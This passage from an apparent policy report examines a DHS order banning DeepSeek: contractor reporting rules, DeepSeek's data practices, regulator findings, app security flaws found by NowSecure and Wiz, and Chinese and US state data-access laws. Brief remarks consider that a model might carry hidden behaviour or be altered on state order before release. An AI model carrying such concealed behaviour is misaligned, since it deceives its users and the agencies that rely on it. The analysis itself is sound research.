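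DeepSeek would also find it harder to use the Constitution than Anthropic did, because American courts give few constitutional rights to foreign companies with little presence in the country. Under Section 4713, foreign ownership alone is not a sufficient reason to exclude an otherwise qualified supplier. Even if that limit applies to FASC orders, DeepSeek would struggle to show that DHS banned it merely for being Chinese, because Mullin also relied on the location of its servers, the security of its software and the powers of the Chinese state.

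A challenge to the ban on open-weight models and third-party products would have a better chance. The evidence against Anthropic was specific. The company admitted to its restrictions, and the court could point to occasions when they had got in the way. DHS's published reasons include no comparable evidence for its claim that DeepSeek's models may contain malware. DeepSeek could also ask why banning only the hosted service would not have been enough, which the FASC would have to explain in its recommendation.

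The challenge could still fail. The judges could find the missing support in classified evidence. They might also accept that an agency cannot reliably check a model for hidden behaviour, and defer to DHS's view that this is a good reason to avoid the model. The April decision is less useful to DHS here, because no military operation depends on whether a civilian agency can use DeepSeek.

The ruling could help DHS justify the ban on other grounds. The majority held that a company manipulates a product by training it to refuse certain tasks. A developer that trains a model to withhold facts about Chinese politics arguably manipulates it too, and censorship would then be a supply-chain risk wherever the model runs. However, a court reviews the reasons an official gave at the time, and censorship is not among the reasons reported from Mullin's order.

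### What contractors have to do

The order applies to contractors through clause 52.204-30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. Some newer contracts use a successor clause, so companies need to check their contracts. Under 52.204-30, DHS's orders apply to contracts with civilian agencies, and the Defense Department's orders apply to its own contracts. The clause therefore does not bind a company that works only for the Defense Department to the DeepSeek order.

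A contractor must search for FASCSA orders in the System for Award Management (SAM), the government's online database for contractors, and check again at least every three months. If it finds a new order that could affect its supply chain, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used a banned product under the contract. It must look through the information it already has, but does not have to carry out an audit or pay for one.

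If the contractor finds such a product, it has three business days to tell the agency what the product is, who supplied it and which order applies. Within another ten business days, it must report what it has done about the problem and how it will prevent a repeat. The main contractor must include the same terms in its subcontracts, so subcontractors have to report too.

The duty to stop supplying the product is less immediate than the duty to report it. A company may not offer a banned product in a new bid unless the government grants a waiver. But if DHS issues an order after an agency has invited bids, the order applies to the resulting contract only if the agency adds it, usually by modifying the contract. Suppose a firm already provides the Treasury with a transcription tool that runs a DeepSeek model on an American host's servers. The firm must report the tool as soon as it realizes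 the order covers it, but its contractual duty to withdraw the tool begins only when the Treasury changes the contract. The order also requires the Treasury to remove the tool, so the Treasury has reason to change the contract quickly.

The clause covers only what a company supplies to the government or uses in performing the contract, so it does not restrict the company's other uses of DeepSeek.

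These rules work well for products that a contractor knows about, but less well when a supplier has renamed the model inside its product. A careful firm would ask its software suppliers in writing which models they use. But two suppliers could truthfully give different answers because they read "DeepSeek implementations" differently.

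## What does DeepSeek's own service collect, and how well is it protected?

DHS's argument about data starts with the claim that the hosted service sends what users type to servers in China. DeepSeek (2026) confirms this in its privacy policy of February 10, 2026, where it tells users that it will "directly collect, process and store your Personal Data in People's Republic of China". That policy still applied in November. DHS needed no secret intelligence to support this claim. It is harder to establish who else receives the data and how well DeepSeek protects it, and the best evidence on those points comes from regulators and security researchers.

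### What DeepSeek collects

The policy covers DeepSeek's app, website and related software. Its categories match those of a 2025 version, whose full list appears in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, an assessment by university researchers of how open the company is about its models:

- **Account details:** an email address or phone number, a password and, in some cases, a username and date of birth.
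- **User input:** typed text, uploaded files, feedback and chat history.
- **Device and network data:** the device's model, operating system, language and identifiers, its IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), crash reports and performance logs.
- **Usage logs:** which features someone uses and what they do with them.
- **Location:** an approximate position, which DeepSeek works out from the IP address.
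- **Support messages:** whatever the user sends to DeepSeek's staff, which may include proof of identity.
- **Payment records and cookies:** these do not apply to the app.

DeepSeek also gives each user and each device an ID, and uses these IDs to recognise one person across several devices. It says this makes logging in easier and improves security. An official who used the same account on a work laptop and a personal phone would link the two in DeepSeek's records. This supports Mullin's claim that DeepSeek may track its users. NowSecure (2025) also found signs of device fingerprinting, which means recognising a device by its technical traits, when it tested the iPhone app. The IDs alone don't prove fingerprinting, because a company that has assigned an ID to a device doesn't need to recognise it by those traits.

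A privacy policy shows what a company reserves the right to collect, which may be more than it does collect. An early version of DeepSeek's policy listed users' keystrokes, which alarmed many people, but a later version does not. *How to comply with new rules for privacy assessments*, by Privado, which sells privacy software, describes a test in which the app collected less than the policy declared but still clearly sent data to China.

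DeepSeek also tells users not to submit sensitive personal data, such as details of someone's health, citizenship or immigration status. Many civilian agencies handle this kind of information every day. An official who pasted an immigration case into the chatbot would be breaking DeepSeek's instructions and, most likely, the agency's own rules, but DeepSeek would still receive the text.

### How long DeepSeek keeps the data and who receives it

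DeepSeek keeps prompts, account details and payment data for as long as the user has an account, and sets no limit in days or years. Users can delete their chat history or their whole account, but DeepSeek may keep data for longer to meet legal obligations, deal with disputes or investigate a breach of its rules. It may also keep data when it has "a legitimate business interest", and gives improving its services as an example. Someone who deletes a conversation therefore can't be sure DeepSeek has destroyed every copy.

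DeepSeek shares all the main categories of data with its suppliers and other companies in its group. It may also give data to police and other public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. Most online services have a similar clause, and its practical effect depends on what the authorities in the company's home country can demand.

The policy has become somewhat broader since DeepSeek (2025) published the version of February 14, 2025. The company has added "foundation model training and optimization" to the work that other firms in its group do with users' data. In the section for European users, it has also added account details, location and cookies to the data it may use to improve its services and train its models. The earlier list consisted of prompts, support messages, device data and usage logs. DeepSeek may only be describing its existing practices more fully.

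### Whether DeepSeek trains its models on prompts

DeepSeek may train on users' conversations unless they opt out by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". In its terms of use of March 27, 2026, DeepSeek (2026) reserves the right to use prompts and answers to improve its services and the technology behind them. It promises to encrypt the text, irreversibly remove identifying details, and use the text only "to a minimal extent".

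Removing identifying details protects individuals better than it protects government programmes. Suppose an official asks DeepSeek to summarise a memo about a delayed satellite. The company could delete every name and email address and still have the cause of the delay, the cost and the new launch date.

The setting also does little about DHS's main concern. It stops DeepSeek from training on a conversation, but the text still goes to China, and DeepSeek keeps it while the account exists.

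Language models sometimes memorise fragments of their training text. If DeepSeek trained a model on an official's prompt from the hosted service and then published the weights, someone with a copy could in principle extract part of the prompt. This is a much smaller risk than the storage of the original prompt in China, because DeepSeek's filters would have to miss the text, the model would have to memorise it and someone would have to find it.

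### The terms for the programming interface

DeepSeek (2025) set out separate terms on January 20, 2025, for developers who use its paid programming interface. These terms contain no clause on training and no opt-out. But they supplement the general terms of use, which include the programming interface in their definition of DeepSeek's services. Together, the two sets of terms seem to allow DeepSeek to train on developers' traffic too.

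It is unclear whether developers can stop DeepSeek from training on the data they send through its API. They use the same account for the API as for the website, so they can presumably find the opt-out setting there, but DeepSeek does not state in its terms that the setting applies to API traffic. In *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, the blogger cncsmonster compared the documents, also found them unclear, and advised assuming that DeepSeek does train on this data.

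Business customers of American companies have had better protection. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised in its *Business terms* (2023) not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services. DeepSeek makes no such promise to developers.

The interface also makes it harder for people to know that they are using DeepSeek. For example, an agency might buy an email assistant from an American vendor whose software sends each draft to DeepSeek for rewriting. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover what the vendor collects from officials, and DeepSeek makes the vendor responsible for telling them how it handles their data. An official who read only the vendor's policy might never see DeepSeek's name. The agency's network records might show only a connection to the vendor, because the vendor's servers would pass the text on to China.

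DHS had a good reason to include some third-party products in its order. A product built on DeepSeek's API sends text to DeepSeek's servers just as the app does, so the same argument about data applies to it.

The vendor would have little legal protection if DeepSeek mishandled the drafts. Chinese law governs the developer terms, and lawsuits go to the courts in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its registered office. DeepSeek limits its total liability to the fees the vendor used in the previous 12 months, which could be a few dollars for a small tool. It also forbids developers and their users from submitting information that needs an export licence. That rule would cover some agencies' technical documents regardless of what DHS decided.

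### What South Korea found

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) has made the most detailed official findings about where DeepSeek sends data. It found that the app was silently contacting servers belonging to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek then withdrew the app from South Korean stores in February 2025, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*.

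The commission announced its results on April 24. According to a summary of the official statement in MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025), DeepSeek had sent information about users' devices, networks and apps, along with the text of their prompts, to several companies in China and the United States without proper consent. One recipient was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. CADE's *Privacy violations* adds that DeepSeek had not disclosed the transfers in its privacy policy when it launched in South Korea.

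DeepSeek disclosed in its policy that it stored users' prompts in China, but not that a second Chinese company was receiving them.

DeepSeek made several changes during the investigation. Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* reports that it added the training opt-out on March 17, after the commission complained that DeepSeek lacked one while rival services offered it. On April 10, it stopped sending prompts to Volcano. It also introduced an age check. It had previously claimed not to collect data from children under 14, but it had not asked users their age.

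The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts Volcano had received, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the company had ten days to accept these recommendations, which would then have the force of an official order. The service returned to South Korea within ten weeks of its suspension.

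DeepSeek's quick change suggests that the service could work without sending prompts to Volcano. South Korean prompts still went to China after the change, because DeepSeek's own servers are there. The commission found that companies received data, but its published findings are not evidence that the Chinese state obtained any of it.

### What European regulators found

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, banned DeepSeek within 72 hours, at the end of January 2025, and investigations followed in 13 European jurisdictions. A year later, Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question* found the Italian ban still in force. Other authorities only issued warnings. Lithuania's SDPI, for example, urged people to think carefully before entering sensitive data or information about others.

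DeepSeek at first replied that European law did not apply to it, but every authority that considered this argument rejected it. The law requires foreign companies that serve Europeans to appoint a representative in the EU. DeepSeek did so only in late May 2025, after Greece took enforcement action.

In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner announced that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring personal data to China, where the authorities might access it. The commissioner then reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. Both companies declined to remove the app.

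Christakis agrees that access by the Chinese authorities is a legitimate worry but thinks Berlin's regulator may have relied on the wrong rule. The EU's restrictions on "transfers" apply when an organisation covered by EU law sends personal data to a separate organisation abroad. DeepSeek had no European office that collected and exported data. Users sent their prompts straight to the company in China, and guidelines from the EU's data protection board treat this as direct collection, which the transfer rules do not cover. DeepSeek would still have to meet the EU's other requirements, such as keeping the data secure and having a lawful reason to use it.

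This distinction could decide a European court case, but it matters little for the American order. Under FASCSA, the issue is whether someone could extract data from a product, and the prompts end up in the same place whichever legal term applies.

Christakis also gives critics slightly too much credit for DeepSeek's openness about where it stores data, since the company probably disclosed the location before regulators pressed it to. He writes that the December 2024 policy did not specify where the data went, and that the February 2025 update acknowledged that the servers were in China. But an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) had already reported that acknowledgement on February 5, nine days before the update.

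By early 2026, DeepSeek had given Europeans a right to opt out of training, but no way to keep their data outside China. It also had not explained what access the Chinese authorities might have to that data. Its concessions to regulators have mostly concerned consent and disclosure, but DHS objects to where the data is kept.

According to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, China's own regulator was also investigating DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, in September 2026 over data that may have reached Anthropic, a US company. Chinese officials had a similar worry to US officials, but about data leaving China.

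### The NowSecure study of the iPhone app

NowSecure published the study that DHS cites on February 6, 2025, when DeepSeek was among the most popular apps in the world. Earlier critics had mainly read DeepSeek's policies, whereas NowSecure's researchers ran the app on real Apple devices, recorded its network traffic and tested how it reacted to a hostile network. They also analysed the app with radare2, which doesn't need the source code, and used Frida to watch individual functions as they ran.

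They reported four main weaknesses in the app's security and privacy.

| Weakness | What an attacker would need | What the attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted set-up traffic | A position on the network between the phone and the server | Details of the device, and a chance to alter them |
| Weak encryption with a fixed key | The encrypted data and any copy of the app | A user ID |
| Stored credentials | Usually the unlocked phone | Username, password and encryption keys |
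| Fingerprinting | The data that DeepSeek or its suppliers collect | A profile that could identify the user |

**Unencrypted traffic.** iPhones have a protection called App Transport Security, which blocks apps from sending data over unencrypted connections. DeepSeek had switched it off for its whole app. When first opened, the app registered the phone by sending details such as its language and operating system unencrypted. Anyone in control of a Wi-Fi network or an internet provider's equipment could have collected or changed these details in transit, and the app carried on with registration even on NowSecure's hostile network. NowSecure gave the example of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American internet providers in late 2024 and would have been well placed to do this.

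An eavesdropper on the network probably could not have read the chats. NowSecure's summary lists prompts among the data at risk, but the server addresses at the end of the study show that the app used encrypted connections for conversations. The eavesdropper could still have learned that a particular phone had DeepSeek installed, and perhaps whose phone it was.

**Weak encryption.** One part of DeepSeek's app encrypted data with Triple DES, an outdated method, using a key written into the program itself. Every user's copy had the same key, so an attacker who extracted it from one copy could decrypt that data from any other without having to break the encryption.

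DeepSeek had also left out the initialization vector, a starting value that makes the same text look different each time a program encrypts it. Without one, an observer can tell when two encrypted records begin with the same text. Krebs on Security (2025), a site run by an investigative journalist, reported that experts considered the fixed keys a glaring risk. But when NowSecure watched this function run, it was handling a user ID that the app had generated, so the flaw was evidence of careless programming more than a way to steal officials' prompts.

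**Stored credentials.** NowSecure recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a database on the phone. Apple's standard networking software may have saved them there, because it keeps copies of servers' replies unless the developer turns this off. A thief would generally need physical access to the unlocked phone to read them. For an individual victim, this flaw is more serious than the others because someone with the password could log in and read the saved conversations.

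**Fingerprinting.** The app gathered dozens of technical details and sent some of them to Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud platform. One was the device's name, which on an iPhone often includes the owner's name. NowSecure illustrated the danger with two imaginary users who ask the same question about nanoparticles. One appears to be a student. The other has a new iPad on FirstNet, a mobile network for American emergency services, and would interest a spy much more. NowSecure acknowledged that many apps collect data this way.

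The researchers also found that a server's location does not always show who receives the data. An address that the app used for Volcengine led to a machine in the United States, on an American telecommunications company's network. An agency doing the extra monitoring DHS encouraged would have missed this connection if it had looked only for traffic to China.

NowSecure sells app testing, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers. But it published the addresses, the settings and some of the code it used, so its technical findings are easy to check. They are good evidence about the app as it was in early 2025.

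NowSecure's findings are much weaker evidence about the app in July 2026, when DHS dated its order. The study was more than 17 months old by then, and developers can change an app with every update. NowSecure expected this. It said it hoped DeepSeek would fix the flaws, withheld the encryption key until the company had done so, and advised organisations to test every new version. Mullin nevertheless wrote in the present tense that the app "contains" critical vulnerabilities. In the passages that reporters quote, he did not identify a version or mention a new test. He may have been right, but the February 2025 study cannot show whether the app still had critical vulnerabilities in July 2026.

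NowSecure also advised companies and agencies to remove the app, and suggested running DeepSeek's model on their own machines or using a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft. It warned that the censorship built into the model would remain. DHS cited NowSecure in its order, but the order also bans the alternatives that NowSecure recommended as safer.

### The exposed database

About a week before NowSecure's study, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the public internet. According to 9to5Mac, the exposure was inadvertent, and the database held more than a million lines of log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. Christakis gives a matching account and identifies the keys as API secrets, which software uses like passwords to connect to a service.

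The exposed database was the worst known failure for the privacy of prompts, because anyone who found it could have read many people's conversations from anywhere in the world. The eavesdropper NowSecure described would have had to be in the right place on the network to learn about one phone.

The evidence is also strong, because researchers saw the records themselves and did not have to infer what the software might do. It is unclear whether anyone else found the database before Wiz did, or whether it contained any government employee's conversations. A company can close an open database within minutes of learning about it, so the episode is evidence of poor security at DeepSeek in January 2025, when the company was struggling with a sudden surge in users, but not of a lasting vulnerability.

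Wiz's discovery strengthens DHS's argument about data in one respect. Mullin wrote about what Chinese agencies could obtain through the law, but a badly protected server would let them, and other countries' spies, take the data without using legal powers. The database is not among the reported reasons for the order.

### The link to China Mobile

The evidence is thinner for the claim about China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that the US has barred from operating in the country. Security researchers deciphered a deliberately obscured script on DeepSeek's web login page and found connections to computer infrastructure owned by China Mobile. Fortune reports that the code appeared to be part of account creation and login, and that it "could send some user login information" to China Mobile.

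The researchers showed that the code could send user details to China Mobile, but they did not observe an American user's details arriving there. The code might also have an innocent explanation. A telephone company can confirm that a phone number belongs to the person logging in, and websites often disguise their login code to hinder bots.

Even if the code did send login details, these would not include the user's conversations. Someone with a working password could log in and read the conversations, but the Chinese state would have little need to do so if it could demand the same records from DeepSeek. A confirmed transfer would matter more as a sign of undisclosed ties between DeepSeek and a state-owned company. The finding is a good reason to investigate the website, but it is weak evidence that the Chinese state has received anything.

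### How much of this is peculiar to DeepSeek?

Americans who use ChatGPT give OpenAI much the same information. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists names, contact details, passwords or other credentials, dates of birth and payment information. The company also collects prompts and uploaded files, images, audio and video. Like DeepSeek, it records data that the user's browser or device sends automatically. It may collect more than DeepSeek, because users can upload their contacts, including people who have never used ChatGPT.

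DeepSeek also trains on users' conversations by default, as do ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to *DeepSeek*, a guide from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company whose products the US government banned. Kaspersky found fewer privacy settings in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT, so DeepSeek's users have somewhat less control. Tech.co's *Is DeepSeek Safe?* concludes that DeepSeek and OpenAI collect similar data and that the big difference is where it goes.

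DHS could therefore make its complaint about account data against ChatGPT too. The fingerprinting is not especially unusual either, at least among phone apps.

Some of the problems are more specific to DeepSeek. The company sent South Koreans' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without proper consent, left chat histories open on the internet and switched off a standard protection in its iPhone app. All of these failures date from its first months of worldwide popularity, and a company can correct them without leaving China. DeepSeek has already corrected the first, at least in South Korea.

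Better encryption or a clearer privacy policy would not change where the servers are. A company in Hangzhou would still receive an official's text in readable form, and how much that matters depends mainly on what the Chinese state can make the company hand over.

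## Can the Chinese government obtain what DeepSeek holds?

The Chinese state could probably obtain a US official's prompts from DeepSeek, but nobody has shown publicly that it has done so. It would be technically easy, because DeepSeek keeps conversations on its own servers, where its staff could copy one user's history and pass it on. It is less clear what Chinese law lets the government demand and whether DeepSeek could refuse.

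Mullin wrote that the law gives Chinese cyber and intelligence bodies extensive authority over private companies' infrastructure, but the passages reporters quote do not name a law. The House committee report that DHS probably relied on for this point is not much more precise. It asserts in one sentence that China's cybersecurity and intelligence laws compel companies to share data. Its footnote cites four whole laws without article numbers, and one of them, the Personal Information Protection Law, mostly limits what organisations may do with people's data.

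### What the laws allow

Four Chinese laws give officials a basis for demanding data from a company like DeepSeek. The laws differ on who must approve a demand, but none of the powers below requires a judge's approval.

| Law | Who may make demands | Approval | If the company refuses | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017, amended 2018) | Intelligence bodies of the state security system, police and military | None stated for requests for help; internal approval to read or take files | Punishment for obstruction | Duty to protect intelligence secrets |
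| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | Police and state security bodies | None stated in the article | No right of refusal in the article | None stated in the article |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Police and state security bodies | "Strict" approval under state rules | Fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) | None stated in the article |
| Counter-espionage Law (revised 2023) | State security bodies | A state security office at city level or above | Same fine as under the Data Security Law | Duty to protect counter-espionage secrets |

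The **National Intelligence Law** is the Chinese law that American politicians usually mean. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", and to protect any secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies call on that help, but English translations differ on how forcefully. Some use "request", while China Justice Observer (2020), a legal information site, uses "may require". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either.

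Article 16 would be more useful to an investigator who wanted DeepSeek's records, because it lets intelligence staff read or take an organisation's files if they have approval and show identification.

Article 30 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) requires "network operators", which include companies running online services, to give the police and state security bodies technical support in protecting national security and investigating crimes. (Older commentary calls this Article 28, its number before the latest amendment.) Operators must also keep network logs for at least six months, so DeepSeek could not protect its users by keeping no records, although these logs need not contain prompts.

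Under the law, information that cyberspace regulators obtain while supervising network security can be used only for that purpose. But this limit applies to supervision, and it probably would not restrain a state security officer who approached DeepSeek under Article 30.

**Data Security Law.** Article 35 of this law requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security bodies collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. Cory (2026), a trade policy consultant, emphasises Article 36 in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, a body that advises Congress on China. Article 36 bars organisations in China from giving any data stored there, however trivial, to foreign courts or police without Beijing's approval, but it does not give Chinese officials access to data.

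Article 36 could still hinder an American investigation. If investigators suspected that Chinese intelligence had taken an official's prompts and asked DeepSeek for records of who had accessed the account, DeepSeek would need the Chinese government's permission to hand them over. The maximum fine for doing so without permission is 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing to cooperate with China's own security bodies.

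Under the **Counter-espionage Law**, state security officers can inspect a company's electronic equipment and call up its data. The US government's counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), warned that the latest revision had extended the definition of espionage from state secrets to any documents or data "related to national security interests". It concluded that the new laws gave Beijing more legal grounds for accessing data held by American firms in China. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, is hardly in a better position to resist than those firms. The state also promises to compensate those who lose property because they helped, according to the English text in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023).

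A company that received a demand under the intelligence or counter-espionage law would probably have to keep it secret. DeepSeek warns users in its privacy policy that it may give their data to public authorities, but it probably would not tell a user whose data it had handed over under these laws.

### How far does the duty to help go?

Scholars disagree most about Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. Some read it as an open-ended duty to hand over whatever intelligence officers want. Within weeks of the law's passage, Tanner (2017) argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that it placed "ill-defined and open-ended" obligations on companies and individuals, and moved China's security legislation from defence to offence. DHS took a similar view long before it banned DeepSeek. A December 2020 department advisory, quoted by Cory, warned that Chinese companies running data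 centres might have to share data secretly even if the host country prohibited it. In a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) treated the matter as settled, writing that Chinese law "compels all entities to cooperate with state intelligence".

Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate, a project that translates Chinese legislation, reads the article more narrowly. (He has no connection with the Korean news site Daum.) In a 2024 essay, he argued that it is far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make anyone gather or share information. His main points are:

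- Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism of its own. The law punishes people who obstruct intelligence work, which is different from failing to volunteer for it.
- Cooperation must be "in accordance with law", and that could include the law protecting personal information.
- The law does not define "intelligence". The best clue is Article 11, which describes information about conduct that endangers China's security or interests and has some foreign involvement.

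Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University went further in the Financial Times, writing that intelligence work under the law "must be defensive" and that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying.

Daum's reading fits the wording of Article 7 better than the House committee's does, because a general duty to support intelligence work is not an order to hand over a database. Gu's claim is harder to accept, because Article 10 lets intelligence bodies use the "necessary means" both in China and abroad. A "defensive" limit would also be easy to stretch, since governments routinely describe their own spying as defence.

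Even on the narrow reading, the prompts that DHS would most want to protect are the ones Article 11 most plausibly covers. If intelligence work concerns foreign conduct that threatens China's interests, an American official drafting sanctions on Chinese companies is a strong example of such conduct.

Mullin wrote about the authority to access infrastructure. Article 16 of the intelligence law, Article 35 of the Data Security Law and the inspection powers in the counter-espionage law all support that more directly than Article 7 does, so the case against the hosted service does not depend on Article 7.

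The dispute matters more for DeepSeek's downloadable models. Powers to read files and collect data do not allow officials to order DeepSeek to change a model before its release. A duty to "support" and "assist" intelligence work might allow this if it is as broad as Tanner thinks. It would be a much weaker basis for such an order on Daum's reading.

### Could DeepSeek refuse?

The Chinese state's power over DeepSeek comes mainly from what it can do to the company and its staff besides fining them for refusing a data request. DeepSeek could easily pay the fine, and a company worried about its reputation abroad might choose to pay it if there were no other consequences.

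Chinese officials had pressed companies such as Ant Group, the financial technology company behind the payment app Alipay, to move their large stores of personal data into state-controlled systems. The companies had resisted, citing consumer privacy. In November 2020, regulators suspended Ant's stock market listing. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2021), the suspension gave the central bank much more leverage, and the bank began pushing its credit database much more aggressively.

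Ant's example shows that Chinese companies can resist for a while, so it is too strong to say they must hand over anything at once. It also shows how the state can win without relying on a data law. But Ant's dispute was with a financial regulator about Chinese customers' data. A company would probably find it harder to refuse an intelligence agency that wanted a few foreigners' records, because the agency could ask in secret and the company would have fewer customers at home to defend.

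DeepSeek also depends on the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the country's public chatbots. Cory describes the agency as both a state regulator and an organ of the Communist Party. Xi Jinping chairs the commission above it. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell whether its decisions are ordinary regulation or political instructions, and a company that angered the security services could not count on the regulator to stay neutral.

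Chinese courts are unlikely to block government access to DeepSeek's data. Cory's main answer to Daum is that China has no independent judiciary able to limit the state's access to company data, and no rule requiring that such access be disclosed to the outside world. The personal information law doesn't provide an independent check either. The Taipei Times commentary points out that the law created no independent data protection agency and left enforcement to the Cyberspace Administration and a patchwork of thinly staffed regulators.

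Daum does not really dispute this. In *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*, he accepts that a company could not meaningfully resist a direct request from the security services. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, the 2017 law partly codified what agencies were already doing. If so, repealing Article 7 would do little to protect an American official's prompts.

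Some companies encrypt users' data so that even their own staff can't read it. According to the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, it is legally unclear whether private organisations in China may use encryption to keep data from the government. A chatbot company like DeepSeek can hardly use this kind of encryption anyway, because its computers need the readable text to produce an answer.

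### Has DeepSeek given data to the state?

The most direct allegation came from the senior State Department official who told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official also accused DeepSeek of willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. The official spoke anonymously and published no document, technical record or example of a user whose data the state had received. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters's questions about its privacy practices. The official may well have seen supporting intelligence, but nobody outside the government can check the claim.

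The House committee's allegation about DeepSeek's infrastructure relies on code in the company's login page that connects to state-owned China Mobile. In its 2025 report, the committee acknowledged that the extent of any data transmission was unconfirmed, but wrote in the next paragraph that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data travels through networks the Chinese government controls. In a January 2026 letter, the committee's chairman stated as fact that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure tied to a Chinese military company. The letter cites only the earlier report and provides no new evidence that the data had moved.

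The committee also listed DeepSeek's connections to the state. The company operates in a government-subsidised technology district in Hangzhou, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied under a professor whose research on drone swarms has military uses. These connections are weak evidence that the government can obtain DeepSeek's data, because many successful Chinese technology companies receive subsidies and the professor's research is unrelated to what happens to a chatbot's records.

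There is better evidence that the Chinese military and police use DeepSeek's models. The letter cites an October 2025 study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, that drew on Chinese procurement records. According to the letter, military hospitals and defence mobilisation planners have reportedly begun using the models, and police are reportedly building them into surveillance systems. Procurement records are good evidence of this because agencies write them to make purchases rather than to impress foreign readers.

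But an organization can use DeepSeek's models without receiving its users' data. The weights are free, so a Chinese military hospital can download them, as an American one can, without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. The committee treats the procurement records as confirmation that DeepSeek is aligned with the Communist Party. The records would be stronger evidence of that if they showed DeepSeek adapting its models for the army or sending engineers to install them. The State Department official alleged that DeepSeek's support went beyond making its models available, but again published no proof.

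The American agencies' joint advisory on distillation in September 2026 is another hint of official involvement. Bot Mutiny quotes its statement that DeepSeek and five other companies copied American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". The government could have known about the copying without directing it, and the data went from American companies' models to DeepSeek, so the advisory is not evidence that DeepSeek gives users' prompts to the state.

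When several governments restricted DeepSeek in February 2025, China's Foreign Ministry said that China had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. A demand that follows the Data Security Law would be legal in China, so this statement could be true even if state security officers regularly read DeepSeek's records. After the DHS order, the ministry objected to the ban in general terms.

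The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, since the people involved would have to keep quiet. Cory, who is very critical of China's system, concedes that public evidence cannot settle whether the state deliberately uses its companies' expansion abroad to collect foreign data or is only able to. He thinks the distinction matters less than it appears, because the legal powers exist whether or not anyone uses them. That reasoning is reasonable for an agency deciding whether to avoid a risk, and the federal supply-chain law is only about risk. But the same reasoning would not justify accusing DeepSeek of spying, as some members of Congress have done.

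### Don't American laws allow the same thing?

The United States can also compel companies to produce data, including data about foreigners. Critics of American policy usually cite two laws. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to comply with a valid warrant or similar legal order even if they store the data abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, was designed to let intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners outside the United States from American companies. A special court reviews the programme's rules each year but does not approve each foreign target.

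Cory replies that American companies face warrants, independent judges and public scrutiny, whereas Chinese companies do not. Large American cloud providers publish reports on how many government requests they receive, but Cory found that none of the major Chinese platforms in Southeast Asia does. He also thinks other countries worry too much about the CLOUD Act precisely because American procedures are visible and people can contest them.

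This describes an American criminal investigation fairly well, but it is less accurate for section 702. Under that section, an agency can collect a foreigner's messages without an individual warrant, and the foreigner will probably never find out. A company can challenge an order before the special court, which is a real difference from China, but most of the process is secret. A German ministry could therefore reasonably hesitate to put confidential text into ChatGPT, for much the same reason DHS gives for avoiding DeepSeek.

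The DHS order protects the American government's own information, so the comparison with American surveillance law does not undermine it, even if that law is flawed. If the FBI used a warrant to get a Treasury official's prompts from OpenAI, the official might have a legitimate complaint, but the American government would still hold the text. If China's Ministry of State Security got the same prompts from DeepSeek, a rival government would know what the Treasury was working on.

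A private American may weigh the risks differently. Someone who fears the police at home more than a foreign intelligence service might prefer a company that the FBI can't easily compel to hand over data. The order leaves that person free to use DeepSeek.

### Can harmless prompts become useful intelligence?

Finally, Mullin argued that data from prompts, combined with public information, "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". To test this, suppose three people in an office that writes trade restrictions use DeepSeek's website during the same two weeks, and none of their prompts contain secrets.

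| Prompt | What it looks like alone |
|---|---|
| Explain the difference between two customs codes for vacuum pumps | A question any importer might ask |
| Write a polite email moving a meeting with a Dutch delegation to the 14th | Routine scheduling |
| Proofread a sentence stating that a restriction takes effect 60 days after publication | A stock phrase from many regulations |

All three signed up with their work email addresses. An analyst with DeepSeek's records looks up the names in a public staff directory and finds that they share an office. The analyst also knows from public sources that chip factories need vacuum pumps, and that the Netherlands has the leading maker of chipmaking machines and its own export controls. A plausible explanation is that the United States is preparing to restrict exports of vacuum pumps to Chinese chip factories, wants the Dutch to join in, and will give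 about two months' notice.

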